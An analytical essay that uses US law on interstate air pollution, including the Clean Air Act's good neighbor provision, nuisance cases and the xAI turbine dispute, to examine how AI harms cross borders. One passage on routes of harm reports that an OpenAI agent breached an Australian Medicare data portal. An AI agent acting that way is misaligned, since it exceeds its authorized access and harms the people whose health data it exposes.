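# Governing AI harms that cross borders: what US law on upwind air pollution offers and where it fails

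## The problem, and the law that manages it for air pollution

A cross-border AI harm is an injury or loss in one state or country that comes from an artificial intelligence system built, run or headquartered in another. The government that hosts the system, the *host jurisdiction*, decides whether to allow it and on what terms. The host also gets jobs, tax revenue and much of the profit. The place where the harm occurs, the *affected jurisdiction*, usually has no say. A *spillover* is a harm that falls outside the jurisdiction that permitted the activity.

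Air pollution produced the same pattern long before computers did. Hall (2008), in *Political Externalities, Federalism, and a Proposal for an Interstate Environmental Impact Assessment*, writes that environmental harms between American states have troubled US law for over a century, and that federal courts and regulators have had only modest success in dealing with them. Revesz (1996) describes the incentive behind these harms in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*. A state that sends its pollution next door keeps the jobs and tax revenue but escapes part of the cost, so too much pollution crosses the border.

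Revesz distinguishes this problem from a "race to the bottom", in which states relax their rules to attract companies, though people often confuse the two. A state could badly pollute its own air without sending any pollution to other states, or keep its own air clean by encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near the state line, so that the smoke lands in another state. With AI, too, a state that waives its rules to win a data center may hurt only its own residents, while a state that protects its residents strictly may still be home to a company whose products injure people abroad.

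### The host's calculation

Call the total benefit of an activity $B$ and the total harm $H$. The host keeps a share $b$ of the benefit and bears a share $s$ of the harm. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it permits the activity when

$$bB > sH$$

whereas the activity is worth having overall only when

$$B > H$$

Take some invented figures. The benefit is 10 and the host keeps all of it, so $b = 1$. The total harm is 30, of which one tenth falls at home. The host weighs 10 against 3 and says yes. It comes out 7 ahead, everybody else is 27 behind, and the activity as a whole has lost 20. Here is what happens as the host's share of the harm rises:

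| Host's share of the harm | Harm at home | Net result for the host | Net result for everyone else | Does the host permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3 | +7 | −27 | Yes |
| 1/5 | 6 | +4 | −24 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 10 | 0 | −20 | Indifferent |
| 1/2 | 15 | −5 | −15 | No |
| All of it | 30 | −20 | 0 | No |

The two net results add up to −20 in every row, so the activity is equally bad overall in each case. But the host stops approving it once the host's share of the harm exceeds $B/H$, which is one third here. A host that bears one tenth of the harm will approve any activity whose total harm is less than ten times the benefit.

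Smaller choices go wrong in the same way. Suppose a filter costs 3 and removes 25 of the 30 units of harm. The activity would then be worth having, because its benefit of 10 exceeds the 3 spent on the filter and the 5 units of remaining harm by 2. But the host bears only a tenth of the harm, so the filter saves it just 2.5 and it doesn't buy one. Most air pollution law deals with this kind of choice. It settles how much a source must cut, and only rarely whether the source may exist.

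The assumption that the host keeps the whole benefit fits AI poorly, because people all over the world use chatbots and gain from them. If benefits spill over in the same proportion as harms ($b = s$), the shares cancel and the host's test becomes the overall test, although the people who gain elsewhere may not be the people who get hurt. If the host keeps a smaller share of the benefit than of the harm, it will refuse some things that are worth having. Showing that a host permits too much therefore requires knowing how much of the benefit stays at home, as well as how much of the harm it exports.

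The model also assumes that a government gives no weight to outsiders, which real governments may or may not do. Where they do, Revesz's remedy is to limit what may cross the border, so that the *upwind state* (the host, in air pollution) has to account for the harm it causes in the *downwind state* (the affected jurisdiction). The Clean Air Act attempts something similar.

### The Clean Air Act in outline

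The Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, divides responsibility between the federal government and the states. For each of six common pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an *air standard* (formally a National Ambient Air Quality Standard), which limits how much of the pollutant outdoor air may contain. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Clean Air Act's Good Neighbor Provision* (2018) that the main standards must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and that they define clean air but don't directly limit what any source emits. The standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, has been 70 parts per billion since 2015.

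States are responsible for turning a standard into limits on individual chimneys. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, gives each state three years from a new standard to submit a *state plan* (officially a State Implementation Plan, or SIP) with its emission limits, timetables, and arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. EPA must approve a plan that meets the Act's requirements. If a state fails to submit an adequate plan, or EPA disapproves the one it submits, EPA has two years to issue a *federal plan* (a Federal Implementation Plan, or FIP), unless the state corrects the fault and wins approval first. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Federalism and the Clean Air Act* (2025) describes the federal plan as a backstop, meaning that a higher government can act, and in this case must act, when the state does not.

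Leaving each state to manage its own air fails for ozone, because ozone forms downwind when nitrogen oxides and organic vapors react in sunlight, and these ingredients can travel hundreds of miles first. A downwind state has to meet the standard but has no authority over the upwind sources that contribute to violations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Maryland state agency complained that upwind pollution had forced the state's own businesses into "deeper in-state emissions reductions" to compensate. The environmental agency of Ohio, an upwind state, objected that EPA's method put an unfair share of the burden on upwind power plants.

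The Act's *good neighbor provision* addresses this. It requires every state plan to prohibit "any source or other type of emissions activity" within the state from releasing pollutants in amounts that would "contribute significantly to nonattainment in, or interfere with maintenance by, any other State". Nonattainment means failing an air standard, and maintenance means continuing to meet one. The word "significantly" leaves some cross-border pollution lawful.

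How much is significant? The Act doesn't define "contribute" or "interfere", and EPA has given the words a working meaning through a procedure in four steps. EPA (2026) sets them out in a proposal to approve the ozone plans of eight states:

1. Find the *receptors*, which are the air monitors that modelling projects will break the air standard, or be at risk of breaking it.
2. Find the *linked states*, which are the upwind states whose contribution to a receptor's pollution reaches a set threshold.
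3. Decide the cuts, by weighing costs and air quality to settle which of a linked state's emissions, if any, count as significant.
4. Make the cuts enforceable, by writing them into permanent and binding rules.

The method requires nothing of a state whose contribution to every receptor is below the threshold in step 2, and it may require nothing even of a linked state after step 3. EPA does not require states to follow the four steps in their own plans, but it evaluates the plans by them. It notes that the Supreme Court has called the method "permissible, workable, and equitable".

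A downwind state can also petition EPA for a finding that a particular major source, or a group of sources, violates the good neighbor provision. EPA then has 60 days to decide.

Under the Act, the upwind state still bears the same share of the harm, so it has the same incentive as before to let its smoke fall on other states. The Act instead shifts part of the decision about that pollution to the federal government, which works only to the extent that the federal government is willing and able to act.

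The law's record is mixed. In 1996 Revesz judged the interstate provisions "wholly ineffective". EPA's large regional programs came later, and the Congressional Research Service found that between 2009 and 2016 the power plants in the main eastern program cut their yearly sulfur dioxide emissions by 77%. Their summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, the ones that matter for ozone, fell by only 15%. Both regulation and market conditions contributed to these declines, so neither figure measures the law's effect alone. The federal plans that EPA issued in 2023 for the 2015 ozone standard were on hold in January 2026, after upwind states and industry challenged them in court.

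### Four routes by which AI harm leaves its host

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats an AI harm as cross-border when its impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one country's territory. This definition is sensible but very wide. It covers at least four routes by which harm can cross a border, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another.

Some of the electricity that data centers use comes from power plants that burn gas or coal, and the nitrogen oxides from those plants drift downwind. This harm is itself air pollution, so the good neighbor provision already applies to it, whatever the electricity is for. But the provision covers only pollutants with an air quality standard, and carbon dioxide has none. Power lines also cross state borders, so the state that has to answer for a plant's emissions may not be the one that collects the data center's taxes.

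Harm can also come from products sold across borders. Tran gives the example of an Australian regional mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, for defamation after the chatbot falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and whose law they should apply. Unlike smoke, a product needs customers, and the company usually wants to go on selling it, so the affected jurisdiction can use access to its market as leverage.

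An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking its own actions on a computer network, can do harm in a place where its developer has no customers. In June 2026, for instance, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Such harm is fairly similar to smoke, because the people affected did not invite it and somebody operates the source and could turn it off. But smog builds up from thousands of chimneys and tailpipes, few of which would matter alone, whereas a single agent can do all of the damage in one incident.

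A trained model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves may copy the weights of others. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an openly released model from a US company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the firm is fairly clearly answerable at home, but it is unsettled whether the US developer is answerable too.

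Released and stolen models are the route least like air pollution. A power plant's pollution clears within days or weeks of the plant closing, but copies of a model that have already been released or stolen remain after its developer closes. The harm also depends on what someone else later chooses to do with a copy, and that person may well live in the affected jurisdiction. With theft, the host never permitted the export, so the calculation above applies only to its earlier decision about how much security to require of the developer, when most of the people a theft might hurt live elsewhere.

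### Harm that has happened and risk of harm

The false bribery story and the Medicare breach have happened, but other cross-border AI harms that worry people have not, including military systems that escalate a conflict on their own and AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. Tran acknowledges that people dispute how likely such catastrophes are and how they would come about. Tran also expects cross-border harms in general to become more frequent and more severe, but bases this on how AI supply chains work and on countries' unequal capacities, not on a count of incidents.

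In theory, the host can account for risk by replacing the harm $H$ with $pL$, the probability of a loss in a given year times its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 3,000 gives the same expected harm as before, 30, and a host that bears a tenth of it will again say yes. The host's share would be even smaller for a catastrophe that harmed everyone alive equally, because the United States has about 4% of the world's people and California about half of one percent.

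The difference is in the evidence. On these figures, the activity yields its benefit of 10 and does no harm in 99 years out of 100, so anyone who judges by experience will conclude that it is safe. Air pollution law does act on forecasts, because receptors are monitors projected to have trouble meeting the standard, but it ties those forecasts closely to measurements. EPA classes a monitor as a nonattainment receptor only if both its projected and current readings are above the standard. Nobody has comparable readings for an AI catastrophe.

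The host can therefore choose its own $p$. If its officials sincerely put the chance at one in a thousand, the total expected harm is 3, less than the benefit of 10, so the activity passes both the overall test and the host's own. Outsiders can't distinguish this government from one that believes the risk is ten times greater but accepts it because most of the loss would fall on other people.

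## Testing whether hosts really favor exported harm

If this account of the host's calculation is right, we would expect governments to regulate an activity less strictly when the harm falls elsewhere. Officials seldom admit to reasoning this way, so researchers have looked for evidence of it in what states and companies build and where. They have decades of data on air pollution but much less on AI, and most of the AI data concerns data centers rather than the models that run in them.

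### Tall chimneys

When the first federal air standards took effect in the early 1970s, regulators used ground-level monitors to judge whether an area complied. A power plant could meet the standard at a nearby monitor by emitting less or by releasing its smoke higher up, and many chose the second option. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Air Quality* (2011) that the United States had 2 chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

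A tall chimney thins the smoke near the plant without reducing emissions. It generally sends the smoke farther and gives the pollutants more time to turn into ozone and fine particles. Congress responded in 1977 with section 123 of the Clean Air Act, which lets companies build as high as they like but gives them no credit for excess height. If good engineering calls for 600 feet and a company builds to 800, the extra 200 feet doesn't count toward meeting the plant's emission limit.

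The chimneys are good evidence that harm moved, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted to move it across a state line. A plant in the middle of Texas had the same reason to build a tall chimney as a plant on a border, because both had to pass a local test. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the experts GAO interviewed could not separate the influence of height from that of the weather, the plant's total emissions, and the heat and speed of the gas. Later counts of chimneys are a poor guide to motive too. There were 284 at the end of 2010, but most of those built in the previous four years replaced older ones, often because new pollution controls had made the gas cooler and wetter.

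So a rule that measured only local air rewarded plants for sending pollution away, whatever their owners intended. Some coal plants apparently still respond to the monitors. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, found that they emit 0.8% more sulfur dioxide for a typical shift in wind direction (one standard deviation) that carries their smoke away from a monitor. The effect is small, but it's hard to see why plants would adjust their emissions to the wind except in response to the monitors. A host that tested AI systems only for harm to its own residents would give developers a similar incentive to send harm elsewhere.

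### Polluters near the border

A more direct test is whether polluters cluster where the wind will carry their smoke out of the state. But factories also gather near borders for other reasons. For example, industry needs water, and rivers form many state lines. Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *How states make their own air pollution somebody else’s problem*, dealt with this by comparing 16,211 major air polluters with 20,536 facilities that generate hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of facility need roads, water and workers, but the wind carries away only the air pollution.

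The air polluters were closer to downwind borders than the waste generators were. The odds that a facility was an air polluter rather than a waste generator were 22.4% lower at the point farthest from a state's downwind border than at the border itself. Moving a tenth of that distance from the border lowered the odds by 2.5%. The pattern was stronger for facilities with highly toxic emissions, as one would expect if wind influenced the choice of sites.

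A state may steer a factory toward the border, or the company may choose to build there because people in the next state can't vote against the officials who approve it. Monogan and colleagues could not separate these explanations and thought both might be true. Their summary of the same research, *Gone with the Wind* (2016), adds that the pattern was weaker in states with strong environmental programs and stronger in states that used more incentives to attract heavy industry. Public policy therefore seems to matter, although this is a correlation.

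Power plants show a similar pattern. In *Environmental Policy Across Terrestrial Space*, Morehouse (2022) reports research with Ed Rubin which found that coal plants sit disproportionately on downwind borders, while gas plants do not. Gas plants pollute much less, so their owners have less to gain from siting them where the wind carries emissions across a border. Their paper *Downwind and Out* estimates that 50% to 75% of coal plants' emissions leave the state within 12 hours, so even a plant far from the border exports a good deal of its pollution.

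The evidence on enforcement is weaker. Earlier studies had found higher pollution near state borders but little sign that officials treated polluters there more leniently. The location of factories could explain both findings, since a cluster of factories near the border will pollute the neighboring state even if the home state enforces its rules evenly.

Rivers allow another comparison, because some water pollutants stay near their source and others travel downstream. The economist Hilary Sigman used data from monitoring stations around the world to test whether pollution is worse in countries that leave more decisions to local governments. After controlling for fixed differences between places, Sigman found that these countries had more of the traveling pollutant but not of the local one. Generally lax regulation would have raised both, so this is some of the best evidence that governments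 treat exported harm differently. The evidence on pollution between countries is weaker. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) found signs that countries pollute shared rivers more than domestic ones, but the estimates changed depending on whether the analysis allowed for differences between countries.

Together, the studies suggest that the incentive changes behavior, though the measured effects are mostly modest and companies may be responsible for part of them.

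### Spillovers and the race to the bottom

These findings bear on a long dispute about the purpose of federal environmental law. Revesz argues that spillovers justify federal action and that fear of a race to the bottom mostly does not.

In this view, states compete for companies through their taxes and pollution rules, much as shops compete for customers through prices. If a state relaxes a rule, its own residents breathe the extra pollution and get the extra jobs, so the state has reason to stop when the harm outweighs the gain. *The Political Economy of Pollution Control in a Federal System*, which builds on Revesz's work, explains that a federal minimum wouldn't end the competition, because states would compete in other ways, such as by cutting taxes. The comparison to shops fails when pollution crosses a state's border, because some of the harm then falls on people who had no part in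 the deal between the state and the company.

Critics objected mainly to the first half of this argument. Revesz answered several of them, including the legal scholar Kirsten Engel, in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*. Joshua Sarnoff, another critic, disputed Revesz's account of the race to the bottom but largely supported the work on spillovers. Peter Swire lists other possible grounds for federal rules, such as economies of scale in handling complex problems nationally, or a national political process that protects the environment better than state politics. Scholars had also challenged each of these.

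The comparison with shops also assumes that there are plenty of customers and that officials weigh every harm to their residents. Neither assumption fits AI very well. Only a few companies build the largest data centers, each project is worth billions, and a governor can announce the jobs long before anyone can measure the effect on health. A race to the bottom is therefore more plausible here than in Revesz's model. But residents can at least vote out a government that allows too much pollution of their own air in return for investment, an option that people in the next state don't have.

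*Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* compared a single national air pollution policy with separate state policies. The national policy did better even though it ignored local differences, because pollution crossing state lines mattered more than those differences.

### Who gains from AI, and where

In air pollution, the factory, the jobs and the chimney are usually in one state, but an AI developer's buildings, jobs and headquarters can be far apart. The *host county* gets the building, construction work and property tax. The *host state* gets income tax and some sales tax, and sets many of the environmental rules. The developer's home state gets the headquarters and the best-paid staff, and has the most direct authority over how the developer behaves. Shareholders may live anywhere.

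States also give back part of what they gain. Virginia's legislative auditors found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the state's sales tax exemption saved the industry about $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year. They also found that a typical large data center employs only about 50 people once it is running. Counties may do much better, though the benefit varies. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

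Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, compared the damage from powering data centers with the industry's economic output. Muller estimated the emissions from generating electricity for about 2,800 data centers, not only those used for AI, and put a dollar value on the damage. For 2025 the damage was roughly $25 billion (range $10 billion to $33 billion), or about 5% of the output of the data processing and hosting industry. In Wyoming, however, the damage was more than twice the industry's output in the state, and in North Dakota it was more than five times.

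A state can come out ahead even where the total damage exceeds the industry's local output, as in these two states, because most of the damage falls elsewhere. This is what the host's calculation predicts. Climate damage makes up about 80% of the national total, and nearly all of it falls on the rest of the world and on future generations. Much of the remaining air pollution drifts downwind from power plants that may be far from the data center. The data centers may still be worth having, since local output leaves out most of their value to users elsewhere. Muller estimates that if AI raised US output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity use would equal only 2.4% of the gain.

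*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, a preprint on 247 AI projects, found that places with more carbon-intensive electricity were more likely to attract them. Cheap power, rather than the chance to export harm, could explain this. Commercial electricity cost less than the national average in all ten states with the most damage in Muller's estimates.

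Hosts bear burdens too, and many voters have decided that these are too great. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a nonprofit news outlet. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

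The votes suggest that the people nearest a data center don't see themselves as winners, even if their state or the developer's shareholders may gain. They also show that local self-interest gives outsiders limited protection. All three complaints are about the building, and if one town rejects a data center, it can be built in another, where the same model will pose the same risks to people abroad.

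None of this directly tests whether hosts tolerate harm from the models themselves. Researchers could adapt Sigman's method by comparing a host's rules for AI harms that fall mainly on its own residents with its rules for harms that fall mainly on others. If a government were strict about chatbots in its own schools but lax about agents that break into foreign computers, that would be evidence of an incentive to tolerate exported harm, though the same pattern could arise because officials understand one problem better than the other.

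### xAI's turbines on the Tennessee–Mississippi line

In one case, AI literally exports air pollution. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, opened a data center called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with on-site gas turbines. By 2025 the site had 35 turbines without Clean Air Act permits or the usual pollution controls, according to E&E News' *How come I can't breathe?*. County officials said the turbines needed no permit. After the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, xAI removed all but 15 turbines and got a county permit for those, Oil & Gas Watch reported.

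For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis, in Shelby County, Tennessee, and the power plant less than two miles away in Southaven, in DeSoto County, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the plant's turbines would need no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* notes that in January 2026 EPA restated its long-held position that such turbines do need permits. By then xAI had installed 27 of them. Mississippi later approved 41 permanent turbines despite strong public opposition and let some of the temporary ones run for five more months.

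The NAACP sued in April 2026. It estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, counted 59 turbines by mid-2026 and calculated from xAI's data that they would emit about 4,400 tons, more than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. In October, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin 2026) put the number of turbines at 69.

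The seemingly contradictory published findings on how this has affected the air cover different turbines. At the request of the mayor's administration, University of Memphis professor Chunrong Jia modeled the 15 turbines that xAI wanted to keep at Colossus 1. The Daily Memphian reported that Jia found no threat to local air quality, provided the company's figures were accurate. Another analysis of Colossus 1, described by The Mainstream (2025), used satellite data and ground measurements and found that the turbines added very little pollution in two nearby neighborhoods. Neither analysis covers the much larger plant in Southaven.

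The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit, commissioned a study to forecast the effects of the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. Its press release, *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), puts the estimated health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year. Of the four communities with the largest predicted increases in fine particles, two are in Mississippi and two in Tennessee. The study comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Mississippi's regulator says the plant can meet every federal air standard. The study and the regulator could both be right, because air that meets the standards can still harm people.

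Tennessee has no say over a Mississippi permit. In February 2026, the Memphis congressman Steve Cohen wrote to the company about the study's findings.

Governor Tate Reeves put Mississippi's motive on record in a letter warning that shutting the plant would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" (quoted in Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The US Justice Department also tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that enforcement belongs to the federal government and that Grok matters to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, and the case continues. On October 30, she ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources".

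Southaven is not a clean test of the export theory. Nobody has shown that xAI chose the site so that its emissions would reach Tennessee, and Tennessee has the data center as well as some of the pollution. Mississippi residents live within half a mile of the turbines. The state accepted harm to them in return for investment, which looks more like a race to the bottom, although some of the pollution also reaches Memphis.

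### When a catastrophe would hit the host too

An obvious objection to applying the air pollution comparison to the worst AI risks is that nobody is upwind of them. Ohio can send its smog to Maryland, but a government that hosts the development of a system able to kill people everywhere puts its own population at risk, so it would presumably be careful.

It would have good reason to be, up to a point. In the symbols of the host's calculation, the activity is worth having overall only if the yearly risk $p$ is below $B/L$. The host, counting only its own shares $b$ and $s$, will accept anything below

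$$\frac{b}{s}\cdot\frac{B}{L}$$

so its limit is too lax by a factor of $b/s$. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the loss 100,000. The shares of the benefit below are invented, and the shares of the loss roughly follow population:

| Who decides | Benefit it counts | Loss it counts | Highest yearly risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The United States, with 40% of the benefit and 4% of the loss | 4 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
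| California, with 20% of the benefit and 0.5% of the loss | 2 | 500 | 1 in 250 |

If the risk is 1 in 100 and officials believe it, both hosts refuse, and the objection holds. It also holds if the benefits spread as widely as the danger. Otherwise, there is a range of lower risks that a host would rationally run and the rest of the world would rationally forbid. This range widens as the host gets smaller or keeps more of the profit.

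Competition gives the host even less reason for caution. If another country would build a similar system anyway, refusing removes only part of the risk. Suppose the United States could lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 by refusing. It would avoid an expected loss of 4 at home but give up a benefit of 4. It would therefore have no reason to prefer refusing, even though the world would avoid an expected loss of 100.

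The objection is weak for smaller harms. The agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal did no comparable harm to Americans, and a fraud or cyberattack can ruin people in another country without harming the host. Even a very large disaster could hurt the host less than other countries if it had better defenses or earlier warning.

It also treats the host as a single person who feels all of the harm within its borders. Mississippi's officials approved the turbines although people in Southaven would breathe the exhaust. Officials would give more attention to a catastrophe that would kill them along with everyone else, but only if they believed the warnings before it happened.

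## Suing the source when no statute applies

Tennessee can't overrule Mississippi's permit for the Southaven turbines. Before Congress wrote the good neighbor provision, downwind states likewise had no authority over upwind factories, and their main recourse was to sue. A state could ask a court to treat the pollution as a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as clean air or safe water. Nuisance law is part of the *common law*, which judges develop case by case without a statute. Congress has passed no general statute on AI safety, and states that sue AI developers now also rely partly on common law.

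### A sewage canal and two smelters

The Constitution lets one state sue another directly in the Supreme Court. Missouri sued Illinois after Chicago opened a canal in 1900 that reversed the flow of the city's river and carried its sewage toward the Mississippi, where St. Louis drew its drinking water. Missouri blamed the canal for a rise in typhoid. To win, it had to show that the bacteria could survive a journey of roughly 350 miles and that they had made people in St. Louis ill, rather than bacteria from some other source. The experts disagreed, and towns in Missouri were putting their own sewage into the river. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that such a case must be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and Missouri lost because it had not proved its case.

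Georgia had better evidence because the damage was visible. Two copper smelters at Ducktown, Tennessee, close to the state line, released sulfur fumes that killed trees and crops in Georgia. In 1904, Tennessee's highest court had refused small farmers' request to stop the same smelters. It weighed the farmers' land, worth less than $1,000, against the smelters, which were worth nearly $2 million and supplied half of the county's tax base.

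The US Supreme Court thought it was less free to weigh gains against losses in this way when the injured party was another state. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), it held that Georgia could have an injunction, a court order to stop, after the two companies had been given time to finish new equipment. One company reached an agreement with Georgia, and in 1915 the Court capped how much sulfur the other could release each day.

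The Tennessee court had in effect weighed the case as the host state would, counting the state's tax revenue in the source's favor. Georgia did better because it could sue in a court that wasn't the host's.

### Congress replaces the judges

In 1972, the Supreme Court confirmed that *federal common law*, the rules that federal judges make themselves, governed pollution between states. Illinois had complained about the sewage that Milwaukee put into Lake Michigan. The Court warned that Congress might replace these rules, and later that year Congress passed a much stronger water pollution statute that required a permit for each source. Illinois later won an order stricter than Milwaukee's permits, but the Supreme Court overturned it in *Milwaukee v. Illinois* (1981). The Court reasoned that Congress had dealt with the problem comprehensively, so judges could no longer add limits of their own,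 which lawyers call *displacement*.

That left state law. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), landowners on the Vermont side of Lake Champlain sued a paper mill on the New York side. The Court let them sue in Vermont, but only under New York's nuisance law. If every affected state could apply its own law, a mill that complied with its permit might still have to meet a different standard for each one. Federal appeals courts later applied this *source-state rule* to air pollution.

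The rule gives the host considerable control. North Carolina sued the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, over smoke from its coal plants, and a trial judge ordered new controls at three plants in Tennessee and one in Alabama. A federal appeals court reversed in *North Carolina v. TVA* (2010). It held that the order would undermine the Clean Air Act's permit system, and that the plants were not a nuisance under Tennessee or Alabama law anyway, because those states had expressly allowed them to operate. North Carolina still benefited from a 2011 settlement with EPA and several states, in which TVA agreed to retire 18 coal-burning units and spend billions of dollars on controls at others.

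*American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) took displacement further. Connecticut, several other states and New York City had sued five power companies that produced about 2.5% of the world's human-caused carbon dioxide emissions. EPA had not yet set limits for existing power plants, but the Court held that the Clean Air Act displaced the federal claim because it gave EPA the authority to set them. The Court did not decide whether the plaintiffs could sue under state law.

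### Boulder's climate suit

The US Supreme Court is now considering that question. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, using state-law claims such as nuisance and trespass. In May 2025, Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let the claims proceed, according to the ABA Journal's *Climate change suit alleging energy companies created public nuisance may proceed*. More than two dozen similar cases may depend on the outcome, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

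The companies argue that the Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims. They also argue more broadly that the Constitution's structure prevents a state from applying its own law to conduct outside its borders, even when that conduct causes harm inside the state. If the companies win, Boulder will have no claim left, because the Court has already displaced the federal one.

*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes a mixed reception at the October 5 argument. Justice Kagan asked what text or precedent supported the constitutional theory, and Chief Justice Roberts observed that people may often sue at home over conduct that affects many states. But Justice Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" against Boulder. The Court might also decide that it can't hear the case yet, because Colorado's courts haven't issued a final judgment. Justice Alito has withdrawn,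 so the other eight justices could split evenly, which would leave the Colorado decision in place. KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) estimates that any ruling is several months away.

A ruling based only on the Clean Air Act would matter little for AI, which has no equivalent statute. A ruling that accepted the constitutional argument would also threaten suits against AI developers. But it might let a state argue that the old federal common law applies to AI, because only federal law could govern harm between states and Congress hasn't legislated on AI. No court has decided whether that common law, which has been applied to smoke and sewage, also covers software.

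The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists a brief supporting the oil companies from Alabama, West Virginia and 24 other states, and one supporting Boulder from Colorado, California and 17 others. Five months after West Virginia supported the oil companies, it sued OpenAI, a California company, in West Virginia's courts. The two positions are compatible if selling a product to West Virginians differs from emitting a gas that spreads everywhere, but West Virginia's suit would probably be safer if the oil companies won on narrow grounds.

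### What an AI suit needs

An injured state can sue on behalf of its residents and its land and air, even if it doesn't own the damaged property. The injured people can also sue for themselves. It is nearly always more practical to sue the company than the government that hosts it. Missouri could sue Illinois because Illinois had created the agency that ran the canal, but a government that merely allows an AI developer to operate is much harder to hold responsible. Victims abroad can sue the developer too. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court automatically hears one government's complaint against another, so the United States and Canada had to agree to arbitrate their dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia.

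The rule that a downwind plaintiff must rely on the source state's law grew out of a federal permit system for pollution. Congress has created no such system for AI, so a court uses the ordinary rules for choosing between two states' laws, which often favor the place of the injury. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies only on Florida law. Florida is therefore better placed than a downwind state, which could not rely on its own law. The source-state rule still applies to pollution from data centers, so if Memphis residents sued over the Southaven turbines as a nuisance, they would have to use Mississippi's law. The NAACP avoids this difficulty by suing under the Clean Air Act.

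A court also needs authority over the defendant. To establish this, Florida cites ChatGPT's millions of users in the state and the revenue they bring in. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers in a place where its developer had no customers, a court there would have a weaker basis for authority over the developer. The developer of an openly released model might have had no dealings with the affected jurisdiction.

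The state must then prove that the defendant caused the harm, which Missouri could not do. A chatbot conversation log is much better evidence of the source than anything Missouri could find in the river, but a court must still decide whether the person would have been harmed anyway. Fault is harder to prove. Tran argues that opaque systems and long supply chains systematically disadvantage victims, and describes proposals to presume that a harmful system was defective unless its developer shows otherwise.

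Finally, a suit can proceed only if no federal statute bars it. A statute can displace federal common law simply by giving an agency authority over the subject. It overrides state law only if Congress intends that or if the two conflict, so state-law claims are harder to bar.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida filed its suit on June 1, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability violations, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. Florida mainly alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe despite knowing of its dangers. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to rule that selling and promoting ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, and to bar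 OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent.

OpenAI first took the case to federal court, arguing that one count, about children's data, depended on a federal privacy law, although Florida had disclaimed any federal claim (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). By mid-September, a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

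On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. These states too allege under consumer protection law that OpenAI made false claims about safety, and they add a public nuisance claim. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

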